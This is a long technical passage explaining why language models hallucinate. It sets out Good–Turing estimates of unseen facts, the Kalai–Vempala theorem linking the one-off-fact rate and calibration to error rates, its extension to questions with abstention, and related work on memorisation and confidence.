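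Those exponents are well above the usual value of about 1 for ordinary prose because they reflect rare words, whose frequencies fall off more steeply. In Fan's counts, words that appear only once make up half as large a share of the running text when there is about five times as much text. With Zipf's exponent for common words, the formula would predict far slower progress than was found in the corpus. The 2,048-fold figure shows what could happen with facts under one assumption and isn't a forecast for language models.

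### Finite and flat lists

An exponent of exactly 1 requires the list to end somewhere, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and no set of probabilities can be proportional to it. If the list has N facts, the fact at rank r has probability 1/(rH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For large N and n, replacing the sum for the missing mass with an integral gives

missing mass ≈ E₁(n / (N × H)) / H

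Here E₁ is the exponential integral, the area under e^(−t)/t from a given point to infinity. Good used it in 1953 when he fitted a curve with a lowest possible frequency to the chess openings.

For a billion facts, H is about 21.3. The table compares this list with a flat one, in which each of the billion facts has the same probability and the missing mass is about e^(−n/N):

| Draws | Missing mass, Zipf with exponent 1 | Missing mass, flat |
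|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 33% | 99% |
| 100 million | 22% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 12% | 37% |
| 10 billion | 3% | 0.005% |
| 100 billion | 0.008% | practically zero |

Under Zipf's law, each tenfold increase in data at first cuts the missing mass by about 11 percentage points. The rarest fact has a probability of about one in 21 billion, so once the number of draws is well past 21 billion, almost every fact has appeared and the missing mass quickly vanishes. With an endless list of facts, the missing mass never reaches a point where it vanishes quickly.

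Monofacts are common whenever the number of facts with a real chance of appearing is large compared with the number of observations, whether or not the probabilities follow a power law. Up to a billion draws, the flat list in the table leaves more of the probability unseen than the Zipf list, and a larger share of its observations are one-offs. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the extreme case, in which n draws come from n² equally likely items. A thousand draws from a million items contain about 999 that appear once. Zipf's law, which people sometimes blame for the abundance of one-off facts, makes repeats more common because a large part of the draws go to a few facts at the top of the list.

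The power law makes the missing mass decline slowly. Increasing the number of draws from one billion to ten billion almost eliminates the flat list's missing mass but leaves a quarter of the missing mass on the Zipf list. Every fact on the flat list is equally likely to be drawn, so the last ones turn up soon after the typical ones, whereas most new draws from the Zipf list repeat common facts.

Different kinds of fact may be closer to one case or the other. Mentions of private citizens' birthdays could be spread nearly flat, with far more people than published statements about them. Mentions of the birthdays of politicians, footballers and film stars are likely to be much more uneven. If a collection mixes the two, its overall monofact rate won't show how quickly more text would improve coverage of either.

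### How older language models set probability aside

Builders of language models faced the problem of unseen items long before neural networks became standard. An n-gram model predicts a word from the one, two or more words before it, using counts of sequences in its training text. Most of the longer sequences that people write never occur in any given training text. A model that uses raw frequencies gives probability zero to every sequence missing from that text, so its log loss is infinite on any new document that contains one.

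The remedy is to lower the probabilities of the observed sequences slightly and leave the difference for the unseen ones. Good's paper has a formula for this, which he attributes to Turing. If n_r is the number of kinds seen exactly r times, a kind seen r times should count as

r* = (r + 1) × n_(r+1) / n_r

instead of r. In practice, Good first smoothed the sequence n₁, n₂, n₃, … because the raw numbers jump about. For the chess openings, his smoothed figures turned a count of 1 into 0.39. Each opening seen once then had an estimated probability of about 0.001, while its raw frequency was 1/385, or 0.0026. Over the whole sample, before smoothing, these reductions add up exactly to n₁/n, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass.

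In 1987 Slava Katz, a researcher at IBM, built this into a method for n-gram models. His model used the adjusted counts for rare sequences, left frequent ones alone, and divided the freed probability among the unseen continuations according to a shorter context. For example, if the training text never has "lemonade" after "a glass of", the model gives it a share in proportion to how often it follows "glass of", or just "of". "Lemonade" gets more than "although", which seldom follows "of".

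Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney changed both steps in 1995. Their method subtracts a fixed amount from each observed count. When it falls back on a shorter context, it favours words that have followed many different words over words that are merely frequent. The standard example is "Francisco", which is common in American text but almost always follows "San". A model that used frequency alone would overestimate its probability after other words.

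Modern neural networks don't need this separate step, since their final calculation gives every token a probability above zero. But they still have to divide probability among texts that never appeared in training. For ordinary language, similarity to observed text is a good guide. Someone who has read "a glass of water" and "a jug of lemonade" can tell that "a glass of lemonade" is likely.

Similarity helps much less with arbitrary facts. In the sample of ten birthday statements, the estimate sets aside 20 per cent of the probability for statements that haven't appeared yet, but it doesn't identify them. If the next one is about a person the sample never mentions, the ten statements give no reason to prefer one date over another.

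## The theorem linking one-off facts to false statements

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the facts missing from a collection, but it doesn't identify them. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in a 2024 theorem about language models. Suppose a model is calibrated, so that it gives statements outside its training data as much total probability as they have in real text. If false statements far outnumber true ones and the model can't distinguish them using the data, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. The model should therefore produce false statements at a rate close to the monofact rate or higher.

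### A simplified world of lunches

The main example is reports of who ate what, when, where and why, such as the one about Alexa Wilkins and her tuna sandwich. Kalai and Vempala call such a piece of information a factoid, whether it is true or false. They make five assumptions:

- The training data consist of n documents, drawn independently from one unchanging source.
- Each document contains at most one factoid.
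- Every factoid in the training data is true.
- Plausible false factoids far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all the factoids absent from them are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in the source. This assumption is called regularity.

In this model, the world is random, including which lunches took place and how often people write about each. The training documents are then drawn from that world. For any learning algorithm, a guarantee with 99 per cent confidence holds for 99 per cent of such draws of world and documents.

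The assumptions hold, for example, if the true lunches are chosen at random from all the plausible ones, and frequencies that follow a power law are assigned to them in random order. A flat distribution and Zipf's law are both special cases of a power law, so the theorem doesn't depend on Zipf's law. The distribution matters only because it affects the monofact rate.

In the simplest version, a statement is true if the source has some chance of producing it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala say that a separate definition of truth would require more notation but wouldn't change the results.

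### Calibration over meanings

The theorem needs a definition of calibration for a model that writes statements from a blank page. Kalai and Vempala put all the statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the average probability of the group's statements in the source. If p is the probability in the source, g is the model's probability and B is a group of |B| statements, then

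g(y) = p(B) / |B| for every statement y in B

Suppose there are ten million plausible lunch reports. Ten are true, and each makes up a tenth of the reports people write. The training data contain seven of the ten. A model gives each of those seven a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other 9,999,993.

This model is calibrated. The seven known reports have an average probability of 0.1 in both the source and the model. The other group has a total probability of 0.3 in both, which in the source belongs entirely to the three missing true reports. But 30 per cent of the model's reports come from that group, and almost all of those are false.

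Calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate, because a model that matched the source exactly would be calibrated and would never write anything false. The theorem also relies on the fact that no learning algorithm can work out from the seven known reports which three are missing.

Miscalibration is half the sum of the differences between the two totals for each group:

miscalibration = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|

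It runs from 0 to 1. Few statements in a real model would have exactly equal probabilities, so the general definition groups statements with similar probabilities, and each group accounts for about the same share of the model's output. The theorem holds for any number of groups.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration over meanings because people can word one fact in many ways, and because even the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated over tokens. Those models hallucinated little because their gibberish wasn't plausible enough to count as hallucination. Trigram models are badly calibrated over meanings because they seldom produce complete statements, which are common in real text.

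Simpler models can also hallucinate if the format makes their output plausible. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used film records with six fixed fields to train models that predict each item from the one before it. These models invented false records.

### The lower bound

Let R be the number of plausible falsehoods for every fact. The main result, Corollary 1 in the paper, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

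hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3/(δR) − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model, writing without a prompt, produces a false factoid. The third term accounts for the chance that a statement outside the training data is true, and for a small loss from grouping. The last term accounts for the sampling error of the Good–Turing estimate.

Take a monofact rate of 0.30, miscalibration of 0.05, a million falsehoods per fact, a billion documents and 99 per cent confidence, which makes δ 0.01:

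| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | given | 0.3000 |
| Miscalibration | given | −0.0500 |
| Falsehoods per fact | 3 / (0.01 × 1,000,000) | −0.0003 |
| Sampling error | √(6 ln 600 / 1,000,000,000) | −0.0002 |
| Lower bound | | 0.2495 |

At least about 25 per cent of what this model writes is false.

The sampling error is tiny for any large collection, but the number of falsehoods per fact can have a large effect. At 99 per cent confidence the third term is 300/R, so with a thousand falsehoods per fact it would subtract 0.3, and the bound in this example would fall below zero.

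The theorem also applies to each kind of fact separately, with slightly larger corrections, which is useful because monofact rates differ so much between kinds. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches report something no other post does. A calibrated model would then hallucinate in about half of its lunch reports.

### Why the probability goes to falsehoods

The proof starts from the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates. A calibrated model must assign about that much total probability to statements outside its training data.

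The total can be slightly lower, because a group may mix statements from the training data with others. Averaging over a mixed group can move some probability from missing facts to known ones. This moves at most 1/R on average, because there are far fewer known facts than absent statements.

To find how much of the model's probability on absent statements goes to true ones, we multiply the probability the model gives each statement by the chance that the statement is true, and add up the results. By regularity, every absent statement has the same chance of being true, and this chance is at most 1/R because facts are so rare. The total is therefore at most 1/R, however the model divides its probability.

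Das and Srivastava describe two ways a model could try to avoid this. It could spread its probability over many absent statements, most of which are false, or concentrate on one, which is almost certainly false. In the lunch example, the chance of picking one of the three missing reports is less than one in three million.

These two losses add up to at most 2/R on average. To turn this average into a high-probability bound, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Allowing a failure probability of 2δ/3 for this step gives the 3/(δR) in the bound. The remaining δ/3 covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

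No proof could raise the bound much in general, because some calibrated models hallucinate no more often than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala construct one that works like the model in the lunch example. It memorises every fact in the training data, divides a probability of one minus the monofact rate equally among them, and spreads the rest evenly over all other statements. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate, and with a billion documents its miscalibration is at most about 0.0002 with 99 per cent confidence. It would still be a poor language model, because it gives Einstein's birthday and a stranger's the same probability.

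### Facts seen once stand in for facts never seen

Kalai and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is easy to misread as a claim that models get wrong the facts they saw only once, which does not follow from the theorem. The wording is also unclear about the denominator, because the rate in the theorem is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts.

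Kalai and Vempala construct a model that has memorised every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and still hallucinates at about the monofact rate. All its false statements are about things the training data never mentioned. The one-off facts appear in the bound only because counting them gives an estimate of how much the data left out.

If a large sample of birthday statements has a monofact rate of 20 per cent, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in new text will be absent from the sample. A calibrated model would therefore also write absent statements about 20 per cent of the time, and it would have to make up the dates, even though it could reproduce every birthday in the sample correctly.

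Deleting all the one-off facts from the training data would misapply the theorem. The measured monofact rate would fall to zero, but the deleted facts would be missing too. The remaining data would no longer be a random sample of the source, so the monofact rate would no longer estimate the missing mass.

Only experiments can show whether real models remember a fact after one exposure. If they don't, they will make additional errors that the theorem doesn't count.

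### Models that only repeat their training data

A model that only repeats facts from its training data never hallucinates under these assumptions. In the lunch example, such a model could give each of the seven known reports a probability of 1/7. The known reports then have a total probability of 1 in the model and 0.7 in the source, while the others have 0 in the model and 0.3 in the source. The miscalibration is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, which equals the missing mass. The bound allows a hallucination rate of zero here because subtracting the miscalibration from the missing mass gives 0.

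If the model instead repeats a training document chosen at random, it states common facts more often than rare ones. Its miscalibration is then at least as large as the missing mass. Either way, the model predicts new text badly, since its log loss is infinite on any statement to which it assigns zero probability.

A mixture avoids this penalty. Suppose a program repeats a training document 99 per cent of the time and uses an ordinary language model for the remaining 1 per cent. It hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time. It also gives every document at least a hundredth of the probability the ordinary model does, so its log loss is higher by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document. That is a small increase when the loss on a long document can be thousands of bits. Kalai and Vempala use a similar mixture to explain why they based the theorem on calibration rather than log loss.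 The theorem doesn't show that good predictors must hallucinate, since a model can have a low log loss and rarely hallucinate. But the mixture is badly miscalibrated, and further training on log loss would tend to correct that.

Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the model in the lunch example puts its spare 0.3 of probability on a single absent report, which is false. Its miscalibration is then 0.3, the same as that of the model that only repeats, but it still hallucinates 30 per cent of the time.

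Das and Srivastava therefore look at a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that if there are a million falsehoods for every fact, then with 99 per cent confidence at least 99.99 per cent of this probability goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model also writes fewer new statements, and under these assumptions it must write none to avoid hallucination completely.

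### How well the assumptions hold

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and errors, are not independent samples, and describe a changing world. They reply that the theorem gives a lower bound even under ideal conditions. This is convincing for errors in the data, which a model can repeat in addition to making its own, but less so for the other assumptions, because violating them could also make the task easier.

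Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains one factoid. They first write that they could allow a set of factoids per document by using more notation. But when they discuss limitations, they allow that documents with several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bounds would not apply. They also note that real facts overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had lunch at the restaurant last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point, so a model could state the second fact correctly even if it wasn't in the training data.

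Regularity is the strongest assumption. It fails even for reports about lunch, because a report that someone ate soup on Tuesday rules out most other reports about that person's lunch that day. The relaxed version allows the most likely statement absent from the training data to have up to r times the average chance of being true, with a similar limit on expected frequencies. The third term of the bound then becomes 3r/(δR).

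Birthdays show how large the third term can be. Suppose the training data give the birthdays of half the people in a large population, and nothing is known about the rest. All 365 dates are possible for each missing person, but the 364 wrong dates for each included person, which are also absent from the data, have no chance of being true. The average chance is therefore about half the highest one, so r is about 2. There are 364 falsehoods per fact, so at 99 per cent confidence the third term is about 1.6. Since no rate can exceed 1, this version of the theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays at that confidence level. Much of the problem comes from Markov's inequality, which gives a loose bound. At 50 per cent confidence the term falls to about 0.03. The 2025 version of the theorem, which adds prompts and abstention, has a much smaller correction for birthdays.

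Habits are harder to deal with. If a woman orders the same sandwich every day, a report that she had it last Tuesday is very likely to be true even if it isn't in the data. Kalai and Vempala exclude such people because their meals are too predictable. Including them could make r so large that the bound would be useless, and a model might hallucinate less by learning their habits. But r depends on the single most likely absent statement, so one person with a fixed habit could make the bound useless while hardly changing how often a model is wrong.

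The regularity assumption also makes a model very unlikely to be right when it states something absent from its training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point to the step of the proof that limits this probability, and relax the assumption to study scientific discoveries.

The bound weakens further if absent statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often the source would mention them. The third term is then multiplied by the number of documents, so it reaches 300,000 with a billion documents and a million falsehoods per fact. Das and Srivastava prove a version without this factor, but it divides the missing mass by the number of facts plus one. With a missing mass of 0.30 and a million facts, the guaranteed rate is at most 0.0000003. Their result about the innovation rate doesn't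 have this weakness.

### Measuring calibration over meanings

The miscalibration term is difficult to measure in a real model because it requires adding up the model's probabilities for all the wordings of each fact and comparing the total with the fact's frequency in the source. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may be infeasible and suggest testing the theorem on artificial data in which each fact has one standard wording.

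They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. They note that this is a different kind of calibration, since in a multiple-choice test the model sees the possible answers and only has to choose a letter.

Nakkiran and colleagues come closer by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

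This supports the idea that pretraining produces calibration over meanings, but it doesn't measure the quantity the theorem uses. Nakkiran and colleagues compare a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right, whereas the theorem compares the model's probability of writing a whole statement unprompted with how often the statement occurs in the source. A model could be well calibrated when asked about a given person's lunch and still write about lunches far more often than people do.

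### What share of facts appears once

Under Zipf's law and other power laws, a constant fraction of the entities in a collection appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. This is part of Kalai and Vempala's reply to an objection they anticipate, that few facts can appear only once in a collection as large as the web.

This is roughly true for the fraction of distinct entities, but their own formula for the monofact rate divides by the number of training documents. Under a power law, the share of observations that are one-offs shrinks as the collection grows, as it did for words in the British National Corpus. The fact that one-offs make up a constant fraction of distinct entities is therefore not evidence that the lower bound stays high.

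Their reply also gives better examples, such as public meeting notes and other posts with unremarkable details that nobody repeats. If collecting more text mostly adds details of this kind, their monofact rate can stay high. But this claim applies only to particular kinds of facts, and it has to be checked by counting them.

### Invented book and article references

Models have often invented references to books and articles, although the monofact rate for references should be low. Authors want their work noticed, and Kalai and Vempala observe that even a paper nobody cites often appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. Very recent papers may be exceptions. For most publications, the theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent titles.

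Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title and named a different university. They dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year was 2001.

Such errors don't contradict the theorem, since a lower bound near zero is compatible with any error rate, but they need another explanation. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but they also have to store many other kinds of information. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to poor model fit, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. For example, a program that can only separate two kinds of points with a straight line will make mistakes if one kind fills a circle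 and the other surrounds it, however many examples it gets.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the remedy of letting a model look up references in a database. But neither paper measures the monofact rate for references or tests how much of the error comes from poor fit. Dissertations may get fewer mentions than journal articles, so their monofact rate could be higher.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

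The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala write that it should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable. They expect post-training to reduce hallucination, with some loss of calibration.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Even among base models, the claim applies only to those that fit the distribution of text well enough to be calibrated. A base model that only repeated error-free training text wouldn't hallucinate either.

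The 2024 theorem also covers only text written without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts can lower or raise the hallucination rate. If the prompt contains all the facts, the model doesn't need to invent any. If a user asks for the names of the fifteen Elves of San Salami, who don't exist, any list of names will be false.

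## Why a model cannot be confident about every rare answer

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the 2024 theorem to questions. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in 2026. In the extended theorem, a model may also reply "I don't know", which never counts as an error.

### Checking answers and giving them

The proof starts from a different task, judging whether a proposed answer to a question is valid. Half of the question-answer pairs in this task come from real text, which the theory assumes is free of errors. The other half combine a question with a wrong answer picked at random.

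Any language model can take this test without further training. For each pair, the examiner looks up the probability the model gives that answer once it has the question, and counts the model as accepting the answer if the probability is above a threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of wrong answers, so for birthdays it is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − valid answers / wrong answers − miscalibration

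The error rate is the probability that the model gives a false answer to a question. The misclassification rate is the share of test pairs it gets wrong. For birthdays the middle term is 2/364, because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

Miscalibration has a simpler definition here than in the 2024 theorem. It is the difference between how often the model gives responses above the threshold and how often those responses appear in real text.

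Suppose real text asks about 100 people's birthdays equally often and always gives the date. Three models have each memorised 80 of the dates and have no information about the other 20. All three misclassify 10 per cent of the test on average, almost entirely because they reject the true dates of those 20 people. They differ in how they answer questions about them:

| Response for the 20 unknown birthdays | Error rate | Miscalibration | Lower bound |
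|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
| One date, with certainty | 19.9% | 19.9% | none |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | none |

The bound is nearly exact for the calibrated model. It gives no information about the other two, although one of them is wrong about almost all 20 people and the other is right about all of them.

The factor of two arises differently above and below the threshold. Above it, the model gives a wrong date a probability of more than 1/364. In the test, that date makes up only 1/364 of the false answers to its question, and false answers are only half the test. The date therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

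Below the threshold, the model's mistakes on the test are the true answers it rejects. If these make up 20 per cent of real text, they make up 10 per cent of the test. A calibrated model must also give responses from below the threshold 20 per cent of the time. A question has two valid responses, and below the threshold each has a probability of at most 1/364. Together they can make up at most 2/364 of all responses to the question, so the rest of the 20 per cent must be errors.

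The inequality holds for language models of any design and also covers other kinds of mistakes. In ten trials, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". One difficulty is that the model processes the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Reasoning helps with counting because the answer follows from a rule, but it can't produce a stranger's birthday.

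### The bound for arbitrary facts

For arbitrary facts, the theory assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed list and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with a response. Each question has a fixed chance of being paired with its correct answer, and otherwise the response is "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N.

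Theorem 3 in the *Nature* article has two parts. For any training method, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. There is also a practical method that produces a perfectly calibrated model and, again with at least 99 per cent probability, achieves

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(W + 1) + 13/√N

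if every question has the same number of wrong answers. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20, the two parts give:

| | A million examples | A billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| Correction for 364 wrong dates | −0.0055 | −0.0055 |
| Allowance for sampling error | −0.1179 | −0.0050 |
| Lower bound, before subtracting miscalibration | 0.0766 | 0.1895 |
| Upper bound for the calibrated method | 0.2125 | 0.1999 |

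With a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 19 per cent of birthday questions wrong, and one method has an error rate just under 20 per cent. If miscalibration is 0.05, the minimum error rate falls to about 14 per cent.

With a million examples, the lower bound is weak and guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8 per cent. Below about 330,000 examples, it guarantees nothing. Most of this weakness probably comes from generous allowances in the proof, since the Good–Turing estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of a percentage point at a million observations. The weakness still matters to anyone applying the theorem to a narrow kind of fact with only a few hundred thousand mentions.

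The theorem also gives no useful bound for yes-or-no questions, because with only one wrong answer the correction 2/W is 2, which is larger than any error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and illustrate it with the old trigram models. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it is wrong at least half the time.

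Some assumptions are unrealistic. Most real training text is not questions and answers, and its mix of topics differs from what users ask about. Kalai and colleagues expect this mismatch to make the error rate even higher. That seems right if users ask about more obscure people than the text covers, but the rate could be lower if they mostly ask about celebrities.

### Drawing the answer after training

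The central step of the proof considers a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. The theory assumes that birthdays are independent, so the rest of the data contain no information about this one, and training would produce the same model whatever the date was. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training ends, with all 365 dates equally likely. The model's probabilities are already fixed by then, so the date it gives the highest probability has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

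The same idea shows that no model can do better than chance in the validity test on such a person. If the model accepts 3 July, for example, it is wrong whenever that date appears as a false answer, and if it rejects 3 July, it is wrong whenever that date appears as the true answer. Each of these events has a probability of 1/730. Each of the 365 dates therefore adds 1/730 to the model's error rate whether the model accepts or rejects it, which gives a total of one half.

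The misclassification rate from unanswered questions alone is therefore about half the missing mass. The inequality doubles this rate, giving the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

This describes the average outcome, and a lucky guess on one very common question could still lower the error rate. The proof rules this out by showing that the data almost certainly contains the answers to common questions. With a billion examples, that applies to any question whose answer makes up more than about 26 in a billion examples. The remaining questions are all rare, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out. Because the answers are independent, the proof can use a much tighter inequality than the 2024 proof did, which reduces the correction for birthdays from about 1.6 to 0.0055.

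### The cost of a confident guess

If a model gave 90 per cent probability to a single birthday for each of 1,000 strangers, its probabilities would imply 900 correct dates, but only about three would be correct.

Training on log loss discourages this. As in the earlier example with one token per date, the table gives the average loss for a birthday about which the model has no information. The model puts the stated probability on one date and spreads the rest evenly:

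| Probability on one date | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 1/365 (even spread) | 5.90 |
| 10% | 5.99 |
| 50% | 6.57 |
| 90% | 8.18 |
| 99% | 10.47 |

The losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that is completely certain of one date has an infinite average loss.

During a single pass through the training text, every birthday is new to the model when it first comes up. Confident guesses therefore repeatedly raise the loss, and training makes the model guess less confidently. This effect is probably weaker if developers repeat the same text many times, because the model can then lower its loss by being confident about dates it has already learned.

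Kalai and colleagues argue that the miscalibration in their theorem should be small after pretraining. They multiply every response probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the average loss changes with s at a rate equal to the model's total probability above the threshold minus the total that real text gives the same responses. If the model's total is 0.9 and the text's is 0.7, the slope is 0.2, so lowering s slightly below 1 reduces the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the two totals match.

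The argument assumes that training can find this adjustment, and Nakkiran and colleagues examine when that is likely. A model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must be able to predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is easier when the answer is a bare date than when it follows a page of reasoning. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and their measurements of base models support this.

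### Facts that appear once

A model can still be confident about a birthday it has seen once. The method that achieves the upper bound in Theorem 3 memorises every answer in the training data, including the singletons, as does the model that Kalai and Vempala constructed in 2024.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why memorising singletons is worthwhile. He studied programs that assign labels, such as the name of the object in a picture. He defines an example's label as memorised if the program gives the right label after training with the example but probably wouldn't have done so without it. Memorising the label of an item that appeared once helps only if the item comes up again. Some of these items are common enough to return, but a single appearance doesn't reveal which ones, so a program has to memorise them all to get the benefit.

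The benefit depends on how often an item seen once is likely to return. In Feldman's example, the frequencies of 50,000 items follow Zipf's law and the program trains on 50,000 draws. About 17 per cent of the draws are singletons, items drawn only once, and each should appear on average 0.47 times in the next 50,000 draws. This average corresponds to Good's adjusted count, which was 0.39 for the chess openings.

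Ignoring the singletons therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, less whatever the program gets right by guessing. Feldman estimates that the loss with ten equally likely labels is about 7 points, on top of the best possible program's 15 per cent error rate. With 365 possible labels, as for birthdays, the loss would be almost the full 8 points.

Feldman describes this as an effect of long-tailed distributions, but his formula requires only that enough of the probability belongs to items expected to appear about once in the training sample. A list of 50,000 equally likely items would also meet this condition if the sample were about that size. If every item that appeared once were far rarer than the formula requires, memorising those items would be almost useless.

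In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found pairs of unusual, similar-looking pictures in standard image collections. Removing the memorised picture from the training set made the program much less accurate on its partner in the test set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* assumes a model can memorise without limit, but a real model has limited capacity. The theory may also leave out a benefit of memorising. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

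### One mention and two

Even a model with perfect memory should not be completely confident, because some statements in real text are wrong. Feldman shows that memorising a singleton is still worthwhile as long as its label in the data is the one most likely to be correct. The benefit shrinks as that label's probability of being correct gets closer to that of the next most likely label.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of published birthdays are wrong, and that a wrong one is equally likely to be any of the other 364 dates. A model whose training data gives a woman's birthday only once should then give that date a probability of 95 per cent.

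Now suppose two sources independently give the same date. Both are right with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. Both are wrong and happen to agree with probability 0.05²/364, or about 0.000007. The odds in favour of the date are about 131,000 to 1, which justifies a confidence of over 99.99 per cent.

The gain depends on the second source being independent:

| What the model has seen | Justified confidence in the date |
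|---|---|
| One statement | 95% |
| Two matching statements, the second certainly copied from the first | 95% |
| Two matching statements, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 97.4% |
| Two matching independent statements | more than 99.99% |

A second matching source adds little confidence if it was copied from the first, because it repeats any error. Removing duplicate text doesn't fully solve this, because a rewritten obituary with the same wrong date looks like independent confirmation. Independent sources can also contain the same mistake, for example if both writers read 3/7 as 7 March instead of 3 July. If half of all wrong statements about a person gave the same wrong date, two independent matching statements would justify about 99.9 per cent confidence.

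Overconfidence about facts seen only once also raises the log loss. If a model has seen each person's birthday once, in a source that is right 95 per cent of the time, it can be tested on further independent statements of the true birthdays. Its average loss is 0.49 if it gives each date it saw a probability of 95 per cent, and 0.76 if it gives each one 99.99 per cent.

### Saying "I don't know"

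A model can be unsure of an answer and still say only true things. If it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365, it can reply "I don't know" instead of picking one. Kalai and colleagues expect that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because nobody could find the answers to some questions, but a model can abstain on those.

A model that abstains in this way is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" appears more often in its output than in real text. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense, if dates to which it gives a 95 per cent probability are right 95 per cent of the time, even though it states dates less often than people do.

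Including many examples of "I don't know" in the pretraining text would not solve the problem, because those examples reflect what their writers didn't know, whereas the model needs to abstain on questions that its own training data didn't answer. A calibrated model abstains as often as people do in the text. Suppose people who are asked for a certain man's birthday give the date 90 per cent of the time and say "I don't know" 10 per cent of the time. If none of those exchanges is in the training data, the calibrated method in Theorem 3 abstains 10 per cent of the time and invents a date the other 90 per cent. If the data do contain his birthday, the method still abstains 10 per cent of the time, even though it has memorised the date.

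Abstentions in the text lower the bound. If half of a billion examples are "I don't know" and a fifth of the rest are singletons, the singleton rate is 0.10 instead of 0.20, because the divisor includes the abstentions. A calibrated model would then answer about 10 per cent of questions wrongly. But it would give a date only half the time, so about 20 per cent of the dates it gave would still be wrong.

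Developers can avoid this in post-training by identifying the questions a particular model can't answer and training it to abstain from them. This deliberately stops the model from matching ordinary text, so the theorem no longer requires errors. Post-training can also damage calibration in less useful ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

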